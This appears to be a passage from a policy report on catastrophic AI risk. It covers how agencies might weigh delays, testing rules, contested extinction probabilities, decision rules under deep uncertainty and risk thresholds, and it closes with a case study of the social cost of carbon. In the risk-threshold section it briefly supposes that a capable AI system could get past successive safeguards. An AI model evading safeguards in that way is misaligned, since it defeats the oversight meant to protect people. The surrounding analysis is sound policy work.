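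The 0.28% depends on a very high value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, and their results imply that today's level is about 47,000 times subsistence. Their baseline utility function then makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, where Jones uses 6. At $40,000 of consumption, a year of life is worth about $17 million, more than US agencies use for a whole remaining life. Replacing 430 with 6 and changing nothing else raises the cut-off to about 16%. An agency that uses the official value of a statistical life should therefore not use the 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner's baseline also leaves out medical gains, and including them would raise the cut-off further.

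### When waiting is an option

Jones's cut-offs are based on a choice between AI now and no AI ever, as under a permanent ban. A pause gives up fewer of AI's benefits, and Jones notes that delaying AI may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds two possibilities, growth without AI and pauses for safety work. Jones's simple version assumes that growth stops when society turns the AI off. If consumption instead keeps growing by 2% a year, there is less reason to accept the risk of running the AI. The optimal number of years to run it falls from 37 to 15 in one case with nearly logarithmic utility, and to zero in another case. With a γ of 2 and a 2% discount rate, the annual risk above which AI is not worth starting falls from 1.7% to about 0.6%.

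Houlden then tested a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause increased welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause lowered the risk to 0.9%. The gain was up to 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses in the other cases were around 0.4%. Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, but reported in 2025 that a coding error had caused the program to miss some worthwhile pauses.

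When waiting is an option, adopting AI immediately is the best choice only at lower levels of risk. In Jones's fuller model, with a γ of 2, 10% growth and deaths cut in half, adopting AI now is better than never adopting it up to a risk of 29%. If a five-year delay would remove a fifth of the risk, adopting now is better than waiting only up to a risk of about 11%. Without the medical gains, these limits fall to 4.9% and about 3.2%.

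Delay is also valuable if people learn about the danger in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. In their example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%. They reached this figure by doubling a survey median of about 10% for existential risk, to cover lesser harms. A disaster would come after 20 years on average, cause damage of one to five times a sector's output, and leave half the sectors that had adopted the technology unable to switch back. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the chance of one ever happening falls to about 8%.

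The best policy in this example is to adopt the technology slowly, over about 40 years if it raises growth by 0.6 percentage points and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Faster growth justifies more caution because a more capable technology does more damage, and because a short delay loses little when the benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, which would give up fewer benefits than a general ban. But they assume that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. If people discover dangers mainly through use, they learn less by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that limited experiments might then be better.

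The philosopher Nick Bostrom is much less willing to wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive now and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He argues that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting, since everyone alive will die without large medical advances. The paper's abstract favors, in many cases, moving quickly to the required capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A post introducing the paper cautions that it leaves out the case for minimizing the risk to humanity as a whole. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. An agency that follows ordinary practice would also count some benefits to people not yet born. This makes extinction a greater loss but, as Jones's figures show, can also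 make longer lives more valuable.

### Where the preferred option switches

An agency doesn't need to choose a utility function to compare a delay with going ahead. Suppose a five-year delay would cut the chance that AI kills all 330 million Americans by a fifth. At $10 million per life, their deaths would be a loss of $3,300 trillion. Each year of the delay, the country would forgo extra output equal to a tenth of GDP, about $3 trillion, and treatments that would have prevented a tenth of all deaths, about 330,000. Over five years, the lost output comes to $15 trillion and the 1.65 million additional deaths to $16.5 trillion, for a total cost of $31.5 trillion.

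The table adds this cost to the expected loss from the catastrophe, without discounting.

| Baseline probability | Expected loss if AI proceeds | Expected loss with a five-year delay | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $33 trillion | $57.9 trillion | Proceed |
| 5% | $165 trillion | $163.5 trillion | Delay, narrowly |
| 20% | $660 trillion | $559.5 trillion | Delay |

The two options are equally good at a baseline probability of about 4.8%, the switching point. A lower bound on the risk supports the delay only if it is above that point. A claim that the risk is at least 10% would therefore support the delay, but a claim that it is at least 1% would support neither option. An opponent of the delay would need a good argument that the risk is below the switching point, for example below 3%.

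The switching point also depends on the other assumptions. It would be 1.9% if the delay removed half of the risk, and 19% if it removed a twentieth. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths instead of a tenth, the cost of delay would triple and the switching point would be about 15%. If the delay allowed a more careless rival to take the lead, it might not reduce the risk at all, in which case no baseline would justify the delay.

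In the last row, the delay removes four percentage points of risk, and the official value of a statistical life is not reliable for a reduction that large. But at a 20% baseline, the delay would still be the better option as long as each life was worth more than about $1.3 million, because a lower value also reduces the cost of the forgone treatments.

### When a better probability is worth paying for

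Economists define the value of information as the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. Information has value only if it might change the decision. If everyone agrees that the risk is between 10% and 20%, the delay in the table is the better option across that range, so research that narrowed the range would not help the agency choose. The same is true if the range is 0.1% to 1%, where proceeding is always better.

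The range of 1% to 20% includes the switching point, so a more exact figure could be valuable. Suppose the agency thinks the risk is either 1% or 20%, with equal probability. Without further information, it should choose the delay, which has the lower average loss. If the risk is 1%, that choice is a mistake costing $24.9 trillion. A study that revealed the true risk would have a 50% chance of preventing this mistake, so it would be worth about $12.5 trillion on average.

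Real studies are less reliable, and their value drops quickly as reliability falls. A study that gave the right answer 90% of the time would be worth about $6 trillion. One that was right only 75% of the time would be worth nothing, because even after it found a risk of 1%, the remaining chance that the risk is 20% would still make the delay preferable. A study has to be right more than about 80% of the time to affect this decision. It also has to be finished in time, and any delay while researchers work has a cost. The calculation also assumes that 1% and 20% are equally likely, which the parties may dispute as much as the risk itself.

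The same study would not help decide whether to adopt the $10 billion testing rule, which is worth its cost at either figure if it removes at least a tenth of the risk.

Research on how much a delay would reduce the risk may be more useful than research on the baseline risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who wants to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling without delaying any advance by more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The regulator can do both only if safety research is productive enough, and so needs a lower bound on its productivity. In Gan's example, which uses a forecasting group's judgments instead of measurements, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its full-speed development schedule, reaching every milestone the same number of months late. Because its computing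 power has grown in the meantime, development needs a smaller share and leaves more for safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator had enough evidence to rely on the higher central estimate of productivity, customers would lose only 4.1% under the plan that minimizes their loss.

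## Choosing when no probability can be defended

The delay example assumed that the risk of catastrophe was either 1% or 20%. Some critics think any figure an agency used for AI would be a guess. If they are right, the agency needs another way to decide whether to adopt the $10 billion testing rule.

### The case against the existing estimates

A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to past frequencies, a reliable model or a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that none of these supports a probability for human extinction from AI.

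Since AI has never caused a catastrophe, people have looked for similar cases, such as animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think these are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that extrapolating from them would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would cover only today's AI, while the worry is about future systems.

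Astronomers can use physics to estimate how often large asteroids strike from how often small ones do, even without records of large strikes, but there is no equivalent method for AI catastrophes. Some forecasts of when AI will match people assume that it needs as much computation as a human brain. Even if that were right, we could not infer from it whether people would lose control of AI.

A record of accurate forecasts is also limited evidence that someone can estimate AI risk. Someone who predicts elections well may have no skill at predicting AI, and the usual scoring methods barely penalize a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing which is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.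 The first method also imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives a zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to round up.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these numbers. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, which a guess does not provide. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The testing rule would meet that standard only if its other benefits, such as fewer thefts of trade secrets, covered its cost.

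### Replies to the critics

One reader commented on the essay that an uncertain risk could be higher than estimated as well as lower. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgment about probability. They also set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk, because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That burden of proof argument is good against a ban but much weaker against a duty to test, because the duty restricts little and the possible loss is enormous.

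Defenders of forecasting add that people can score a stated number later, which they cannot do with a phrase like "a serious risk". In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These results don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier claim that superforecasters deserved more trust than AI experts, but they don't show that either group can predict extinction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks.

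Another reader's comment shows why a baseline probability is hard to define for AI. A climate analyst can describe a world without climate policy, because few companies would cut emissions without it. AI developers, however, make their systems more controllable even without regulation, because customers want products that follow instructions. When an expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, it is therefore unclear how much of this safety work the estimate assumes. An agency that collects estimates should state in its question how much safety work to assume.

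### How far apart the estimates are

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the number makes a guess sound scientific. Shendruk also restated the period as "by 2030", which is less than half the decade Hubinger gave.

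*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects other public estimates. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, gave no number but called the outcome much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

| Who | Estimate | Event and period |
|---|---|---|
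| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", no period stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome, no period stated |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Death of all humans within a decade |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no period stated |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Median 3% | Extinction by 2100 |
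| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Median 0.38% | Extinction by 2100 |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they refer to different events and periods. Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, among people who chose to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. Wording can also have a large effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey in which the median date moved by more than 69 years when the question was about automating all labor instead of matching a typical person in most jobs.

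### Whether every choice implies a probability

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some events there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability. His examples included a European war and the price of copper in twenty years. Kay and King take the same view and would describe catastrophes only in stories. In an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, a political scientist could probably be talked into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

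The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risks with a probability and uncertainties without one. He argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, whatever they say. Someone who says the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway is unknowable, but takes the subway to work, must think the chance is small. Phillips-Robins applies this argument to officials. A person can refuse a bet, but a government that does nothing about AI has still made a choice, and society bears the loss if that choice is wrong. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which no probability can be given, or none that the parties accept. Phillips-Robins calls the idea incoherent in practical policymaking.

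A related argument is that people whose probabilities are inconsistent will lose money. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, so they pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth $1 if it rains and the other worth $1 if it doesn't. They have paid $1.20 and will certainly get back $1. This is a good reason to keep one's probabilities consistent, but 1% and 20% can each be consistent, so the argument doesn't help to choose between them.

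Friedman is right that officials cannot avoid choosing, but their choice implies only a range for how much a rule reduces risk, not a particular number. If an agency adopts the testing rule to prevent a disaster with one million deaths, it acts as if the rule lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, the break-even value. If it rejects the rule, it acts as if the reduction is smaller.

People also make choices that fit no single probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they expect more than 30. They seem to be avoiding unknown odds. Economists disagree about whether this is a mistake.

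Keynes's side has a weakness too, because what counts as unknowable changes. Forecasters now give probabilities for wars, one of his examples, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training improves forecasts in geopolitics. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, but they think the current evidence about AI is too thin. More evidence could change that.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts for more than one number. Imagine a die with three visible sides, one of which has a star, and three hidden sides. Lohn calls the share of sides known to have a star, one in six, the "belief" in a star. The "plausibility" is four in six, because only two sides are known to be blank. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. Lohn applies this to a group of experts who were worried about AI and gave a 25% chance of existential catastrophe,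 250 times the figure from a group of skeptics. The 25% could come from strong evidence on both sides, or from a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, which would mean the experts know almost nothing.

An agency could use the lower number as a cautious minimum. A 0.1% chance that all 330 million Americans die could justify the testing rule, but not the five-year delay.

### Decision rules that need less than a probability

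The example below compares no rule, the testing rule and the five-year delay. It assumes that testing removes a tenth of the risk, and that the delay removes a fifth and costs $31.5 trillion, as before. The catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, a loss valued at $3,300 trillion. Experts put the baseline probability at 0.001%, 1% or 10%, and the agency cannot say who is right. The table shows each option's cost plus the expected loss that remains, without discounting.

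| Option | Baseline of 0.001% | Baseline of 1% | Baseline of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $33 billion | $33 trillion | $330 trillion |
| Testing rule | $40 billion | $29.7 trillion | $297 trillion |
| Five-year delay | $31.5 trillion | $57.9 trillion | $295.5 trillion |

Maximin ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Everyone could die under all three options, so the worst outcomes differ only in what the government has already spent. Maximin therefore chooses no rule, the cheapest option, which is not what people who favor caution intend. It would choose a permanent ban if a ban made the catastrophe impossible, at any cost below $3,300 trillion. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious hidden defect. Regulators who followed maximin would reject the drug.

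Under most versions of the precautionary principle, governments should act against a grave threat without waiting for proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that this is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Even if courts agreed, they would still have to decide how much a state must do. Precautions can also be dangerous. In the example, 1.65 million people die because the delay makes medical treatments arrive later.

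Sunstein makes this criticism of the general principle. His own narrower version calls for the least costly precautions against catastrophe. In the example, it favors the testing rule and probably not the delay. The difficulty is deciding which catastrophes are plausible enough to count. If every imaginable catastrophe counted, governments would also have to prepare for an alien invasion. Phillips-Robins argues that any threshold of plausibility is itself a probability.

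Another approach is to use all three of the experts' probabilities. Under the strictest version, the agency makes a change only if it is an improvement under every estimate. The testing rule fails because at 0.001% it costs about $7 billion more than it saves, so the agency does nothing. Under a more cautious version, the agency considers only the most pessimistic estimate, 10%. It then chooses the delay, which is $1.5 trillion better than testing at that probability but $28 trillion worse at 1%.

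The agency could also minimize its largest possible regret, which is how much worse the option it chose turns out than the best option would have. The largest regret is about $1.5 trillion for testing, $31.5 trillion for the delay and $34.5 trillion for no rule, so an agency using this method would choose testing.

All these results depend on whose estimates the agency includes, so it has to defend a list of probabilities instead of a single one. If the highest estimate were 9% instead of 10%, the agency would choose testing under the pessimistic method. At 20%, the agency would choose the delay under the regret method. If it included Yampolskiy's 99.99%, it would choose the delay under both methods.

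In robust decision making, analysts look for an option that gives acceptable results across many scenarios, including pessimistic ones, and then search for the conditions under which it fails. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) recommends that EPA use it, together with scenario analysis, when uncertainty is deep. In the example, testing is the best option or close to it on all three estimates. It would fail if it did not reduce the risk. With the same three baselines, it still has the smallest maximum regret if it removes only about a hundredth of the risk, but not if it removes none.

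The agency would then know what to monitor. It could adopt the testing rule, check whether tests find dangers and whether developers fix them, and prepare a delay in case they don't. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation of policies compatible with a range of risk estimates. But officials still have to decide what result is acceptable and which scenarios are too far-fetched to include.

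### When very large losses break the calculation

Cost-benefit analysis can also fail when an analyst does have probabilities. Extremes in a quantity such as height are so rare that they hardly affect the average, but in a "fat-tailed" quantity they are common enough to dominate it. Phillips-Robins gives the example of US share prices, whose largest monthly fall between 1871 and 2021 was 26.4%. The largest fall would have been about 15% if share prices had followed the bell curve that describes height. Wars and pandemics are also fat-tailed.

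The economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem shows that the expected loss from such a risk can be infinite. Suppose that each time a disaster halves what people have left to consume, the loss of wellbeing doubles, and that each further halving is half as likely as the one before. Each halving then adds the same amount to the expected loss, and because there is no last halving, the total has no limit. If each further halving were only a quarter as likely as the one before, the amounts would shrink and the total would be finite. Taken literally, an infinite expected loss means that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk.

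The key assumption is that wellbeing can fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. Phillips-Robins adds that extinction limits the loss, and that treating extinction as infinitely bad is implausible because people accept some risk of death for the sake of other things.

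The formula for the testing rule gives a finite result because it caps the loss at the value of 330 million lives, or $3,300 trillion, but the result then depends on that cap. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion or more. If the cap were $600 trillion, the rule would have to reduce the risk 5.5 times as much to break even.

A finite loss can still be large enough to dominate every other consideration. Suppose an analyst counts 100 trillion future people as lost if humanity dies out, and values each at $10 million. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million would be worth $10 trillion, a thousand times the cost of the testing rule. Posner's example was the fear that a particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but a large enough loss would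 justify a ban even so. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

Ignoring tiny probabilities altogether is unsatisfactory. Most people would accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for saving vastly more lives. If they make that trade often enough, they end up with a negligible chance of saving an enormous number. Phillips-Robins notes that anyone who rejects this final option has to say which of the trades was wrong.

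His own answer is to distrust extravagant claims in proportion to their size. Suppose past measures of some kind saved about zero lives on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A new measure is estimated to save 1,000 lives, with a standard error of 1,000. The standard way to combine the two gives an estimate of 500. If the new measure is instead estimated to save 10,000 lives, with a standard error of 10,000, the combined estimate is only about 100. This works because the example assumes past results follow a bell curve, so the method is less reliable for fat-tailed risks, where a few measures might save millions.

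The lack of a defensible probability matters less to the AI debate than people sometimes suggest. Even if the chance of losing 330 million people were 0.01%, far below any figure in the table of estimates, the testing rule would have to remove only about 3% of the risk to justify its cost. Whether it could do so is an ordinary question about how well testing works.

### Limits on acceptable risk

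Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants often set a maximum risk instead of comparing costs with benefits in each case. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour in US aviation. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

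Applied to AI, the upper British limit would allow about a 0.1% chance per decade that everyone dies. If the baseline risk is 1%, a testing rule that removes a tenth of it leaves a risk nine times the limit. The rule would easily pass a cost-benefit test, but the regulator would have to require much more. If the baseline is 0.05%, the risk is already below the limit. A regulator that applied only this limit would not have to adopt the testing rule, even though the rule would cost $10 billion and prevent an expected loss of $165 billion. Under the full British system, the regulator would probably have to adopt the rule, because its cost is far from disproportionate to its benefit.

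The regulator therefore needs a probability to know whether AI meets the limit. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, between the two British limits. The AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, well above both. The percentages from a survey of 272 experts cannot be compared with a limit on deaths, because the survey counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody died. MIT Sloan's report on the survey nevertheless describes catastrophic risks from AI as far above standard limits.

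Aircraft engineers can check their limit by calculation instead of flying for billions of hours. If an aircraft can land with any one of three independent systems, and each fails once in a thousand hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. AI developers lack reliable failure rates for their safeguards, and a capable system that got past one safeguard might get past the others in the same way.

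Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to decide such questions alone. They advise companies to rely mainly on limits on a system's abilities, such as the ability to help someone obtain a biological weapon, because testers can measure abilities more easily than risk. But deciding which ability is too dangerous requires judging how much it raises the chance of harm. They found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster, not how likely it was to. They also warn that limits on risk give a company a reason to produce low estimates, so a regulator that set such limits would want estimates from someone other than the developer.

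## Turning a scientific panel's range into a regulatory number

A regulator who distrusts developers' estimates of AI risk could ask an official scientific panel for one. US agencies have already used such a panel's findings in climate policy. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate research. From 2010, US officials used one of its findings to calculate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. An agency multiplies this value by the tonnes a rule would prevent to get the rule's climate benefit.

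To estimate the social cost of carbon, US officials used the IPCC's range for how much the Earth warms as carbon dioxide rises. They made most of the other choices themselves, and some of those choices changed the estimate severalfold. Since 2017, successive presidents have cut the figure, restored it and withdrawn it, largely without disputing the IPCC's range.

The practice began with a 2008 ruling in which the federal appeals court for the western states sent back a fuel economy rule because the Department of Transportation had put no value on reducing carbon emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied widely but held that the value was "certainly not zero", as quoted in EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). Agencies then chose their own values. One Department of Transportation rule used $2 a tonne for damage in the United States and $33 for damage worldwide.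 In 2009 the White House convened an interagency group to agree on common values.

### The IPCC's 2007 statement

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles from its preindustrial level and stays there. Scientists can't measure it directly, so they infer it from the warming of the past century, the cooling after volcanic eruptions, temperatures in the last ice age, and climate models.

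The IPCC (2007) summed up this evidence in a statement with four parts:

- Climate sensitivity is "likely" between 2°C and 4.5°C.
- The most likely value is about 3°C, which the IPCC also called its best estimate.
- It is "very likely" above 1.5°C.
- Values well above 4.5°C "cannot be excluded", although they generally agree less well with observations.

In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability above 66% and "very likely" means one above 90%. The statement therefore mostly gives minimum probabilities. It allows up to a third of the probability to lie outside the range of 2°C to 4.5°C, without dividing that third between low and high values or setting an upper limit on the temperature. The IPCC did not publish a single probability distribution, writing that researchers had no well-established formal way to derive one from studies that made different assumptions.

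### Fitting a curve to the statement

The interagency group needed a full distribution, because it planned to run thousands of simulations with different values of climate sensitivity. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) describes how it got one. After consulting several lead authors of the IPCC chapter, the group took four mathematical curves and adjusted each to meet three conditions:

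1. The median is 3°C, so higher and lower values are equally likely.
2. The probability of a value between 2°C and 4.5°C is two-thirds.
3. The probability of a value below 0°C or above 10°C is zero.

The table shows how much the four curves still differed. Under each curve, there is a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds the value in the last column.

| Curve | Chance of less than 1.5°C | Average | 95th percentile |
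|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and Baker | 1.3% | 3.50°C | 7.14°C |
| Log-normal | 5.0% | 3.28°C | 5.97°C |
| Gamma | 7.0% | 3.19°C | 5.59°C |
| Weibull | 10.2% | 3.07°C | 5.17°C |

The group chose the first curve, which the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker had published in 2007. It was the only one of the four with a basis in climate physics. Its 95th percentile was also close to 7.2°C, the typical figure in 21 earlier studies. The group acknowledged as a drawback that the curve gives very low values a lower probability than the IPCC did.

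All three conditions are more exact than the IPCC's statement. The group replaced "above 66%", which is a minimum, with a probability of exactly two-thirds. It also treated the "most likely value" as the median, although strictly the phrase means the peak of the curve. With the Roe and Baker curve, setting the peak at 3°C instead would have raised the 95th percentile to 8.6°C, and setting the average at 3°C would have lowered it to 5.6°C.

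The group also attributed the 10°C limit to the IPCC, but the IPCC's own statement has no upper limit. The IPCC had cut off other researchers' curves at 10°C "for consistency" when it plotted them together.

### Why the curve has a long upper tail

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, started from a short formula:

climate sensitivity = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warming causes other changes, called feedbacks, that add to it. Warmer air, for example, holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. In the formula, f is the share of the total warming that comes from feedbacks.

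| Feedback share (f) | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2°C |
| 0.6 | 3°C |
| 0.8 | 6°C |
| 0.9 | 12°C |

If scientists estimate f at 0.6, the Earth warms by 1°C less than they expected if f is really 0.4, but by 3°C more if it is really 0.8. Roe and Baker assumed that errors in f follow a symmetrical bell curve, and the formula stretches the upper half of that curve into a long tail of high temperatures. The formula breaks down at an f of 1, because each bit of warming would cause as much again.

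Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of individual feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of climate sensitivity estimates. That was too pessimistic about the IPCC's likely range, which narrowed from 2.5°C wide in 2007 to 1.5°C wide in 2021.

The 10°C limit removes much of the tail. The group's three conditions imply that f averages about 0.62, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Without the limit, about 8% of the probability would lie above 10°C, including about 2% where f is 1 or more and the formula no longer works.

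### From degrees to dollars

The group used three economic models of climate change, called DICE, PAGE and FUND. Each converts emissions into temperatures, and temperatures into lost income or its equivalent. The calculation had four steps:

1. Choose one of five projections of population, income and emissions.
2. Draw a value of climate sensitivity from the Roe and Baker curve, and calculate the damage in each year to 2300.
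3. Add a small amount of carbon dioxide in one year and calculate the damage again.
4. Discount the extra damage to the year of the emission, and divide it by the number of tonnes added.

The group did this 10,000 times for every combination of model and projection, using discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%, which produced 45 distributions. It gave the models and projections equal weight but kept the discount rates separate. For a tonne emitted in 2010, the average damage was $5 at 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%, in 2007 dollars. The group treated $21 as its central value. It added a fourth value of $65, the 95th percentile at 3%, to represent unlikely but severe outcomes.

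Agencies could reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these values they used. A rule that cost $2 billion and prevented 100 million tonnes of emissions in 2010 would have had a benefit of $2.1 billion at a 3% discount rate but $470 million at 5%.

### Which choices mattered most

The next table starts from the central value of $21 and changes one choice at a time, using the group's published results.

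| Choice | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate: 5% or 2.5% | $5 | $35 |
| Economic model: FUND alone or PAGE alone | $6 | $30 |
| Projection of population, income and emissions: lowest or highest result | $17 | $28 |
| Damage counted: United States only or worldwide | $1.50 to $5 | $21 |
| Summary value: average or 95th percentile | $21 | $65 |

None of these choices came from the IPCC's statement on climate sensitivity. The discount rate has such a large effect because much of the damage occurs decades or centuries after the emission. The group based its rates mainly on market interest rates and conceded that economists had no consensus on the right rate for such long periods.

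In *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called it generally inappropriate to average results across different discount rates. They reasoned that the discount rate can reflect a value judgment about how much the future should count, so averaging treats a disagreement about values as if it were scientific uncertainty.

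The effect of the climate sensitivity curve is harder to put in dollars, because the group's main results use only one curve. A rough calculation can assume that damage rises with the square of the eventual warming, so that 6°C does four times as much harm as 3°C. Average damage is then about 40% higher under the Roe and Baker curve than under the Weibull curve. Raising the temperature limit from 10°C to 20°C, with the same values of f, would add about 45% more. With no limit, the average would be infinite, similar to the problem in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

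These percentages probably overstate the effect on the social cost of carbon. The National Academies note that in DICE and FUND, a climate with higher sensitivity takes longer to warm fully, so more of the damage comes late and discounting reduces its present value. Even without accounting for this delay, the choice among the four curves matters far less than the choice between discount rates of 2.5% and 5%.

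Critics often focused on the climate science. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2016) wrote in *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* that her main concern was the group's use of "indefensible values of climate sensitivity". When asked about climate sensitivity, the National Academies replied that updating it alone might not significantly improve the estimates.

Two parts of the calculation are closer to the problem of AI risk. One is how people will behave in the future. The group considered assigning a probability to each of the five projections but found too little information to do so rigorously. It then weighted them equally in the average, which has the same effect as calling them equally likely.

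At 2.5°C of warming, DICE included a 4% chance of a catastrophe with very large economic costs. The chance in PAGE was near zero, and FUND did not include such events. The DICE figure came from a 1994 survey of experts, not from an IPCC probability. The interagency group also cited a later survey, which implied that warming of about 2°C to 4°C would bring at least a 16–36% chance of crossing a tipping point, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. It warned that a tipping point is not necessarily an economic catastrophe, so the surveys are not directly comparable. The official value therefore depended on modelers' judgments about the chance of catastrophe.

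### Revisions and reversals

The IPCC changed its range twice after 2007. In 2013 it widened the likely range to 1.5°C to 4.5°C and gave no best estimate, because different lines of evidence disagreed. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5°C to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

The interagency group asked the National Academies whether to refit its curve to the 2013 range, and they advised against it. Climate sensitivity describes warming after the climate has fully adjusted, which takes centuries, and other measures are more useful for predicting warming over less than a century. *Valuing Climate Damages* (January 2017) recommended rebuilding the whole calculation from separate parts for population and emissions, climate, damage, and discounting.

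Two months later, President Trump disbanded the group and withdrew its estimates. EPA began counting only damage within the United States and using discount rates of 3% and 7%. The central value fell from about $50 a tonne to about $7 at 3% and about $1 at 7%. EPA kept the group's other methods, including the climate sensitivity curve, so the fall was not due to any change in the climate science.

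President Biden re-established the group in January 2021, and it restored the earlier worldwide estimates, adjusted for inflation. EPA published its own revision in November 2023, estimating that a tonne emitted in 2020 causes $120, $190 or $340 of damage in 2020 dollars, using discount rates that start at 2.5%, 2% or 1.5% respectively and change over time.

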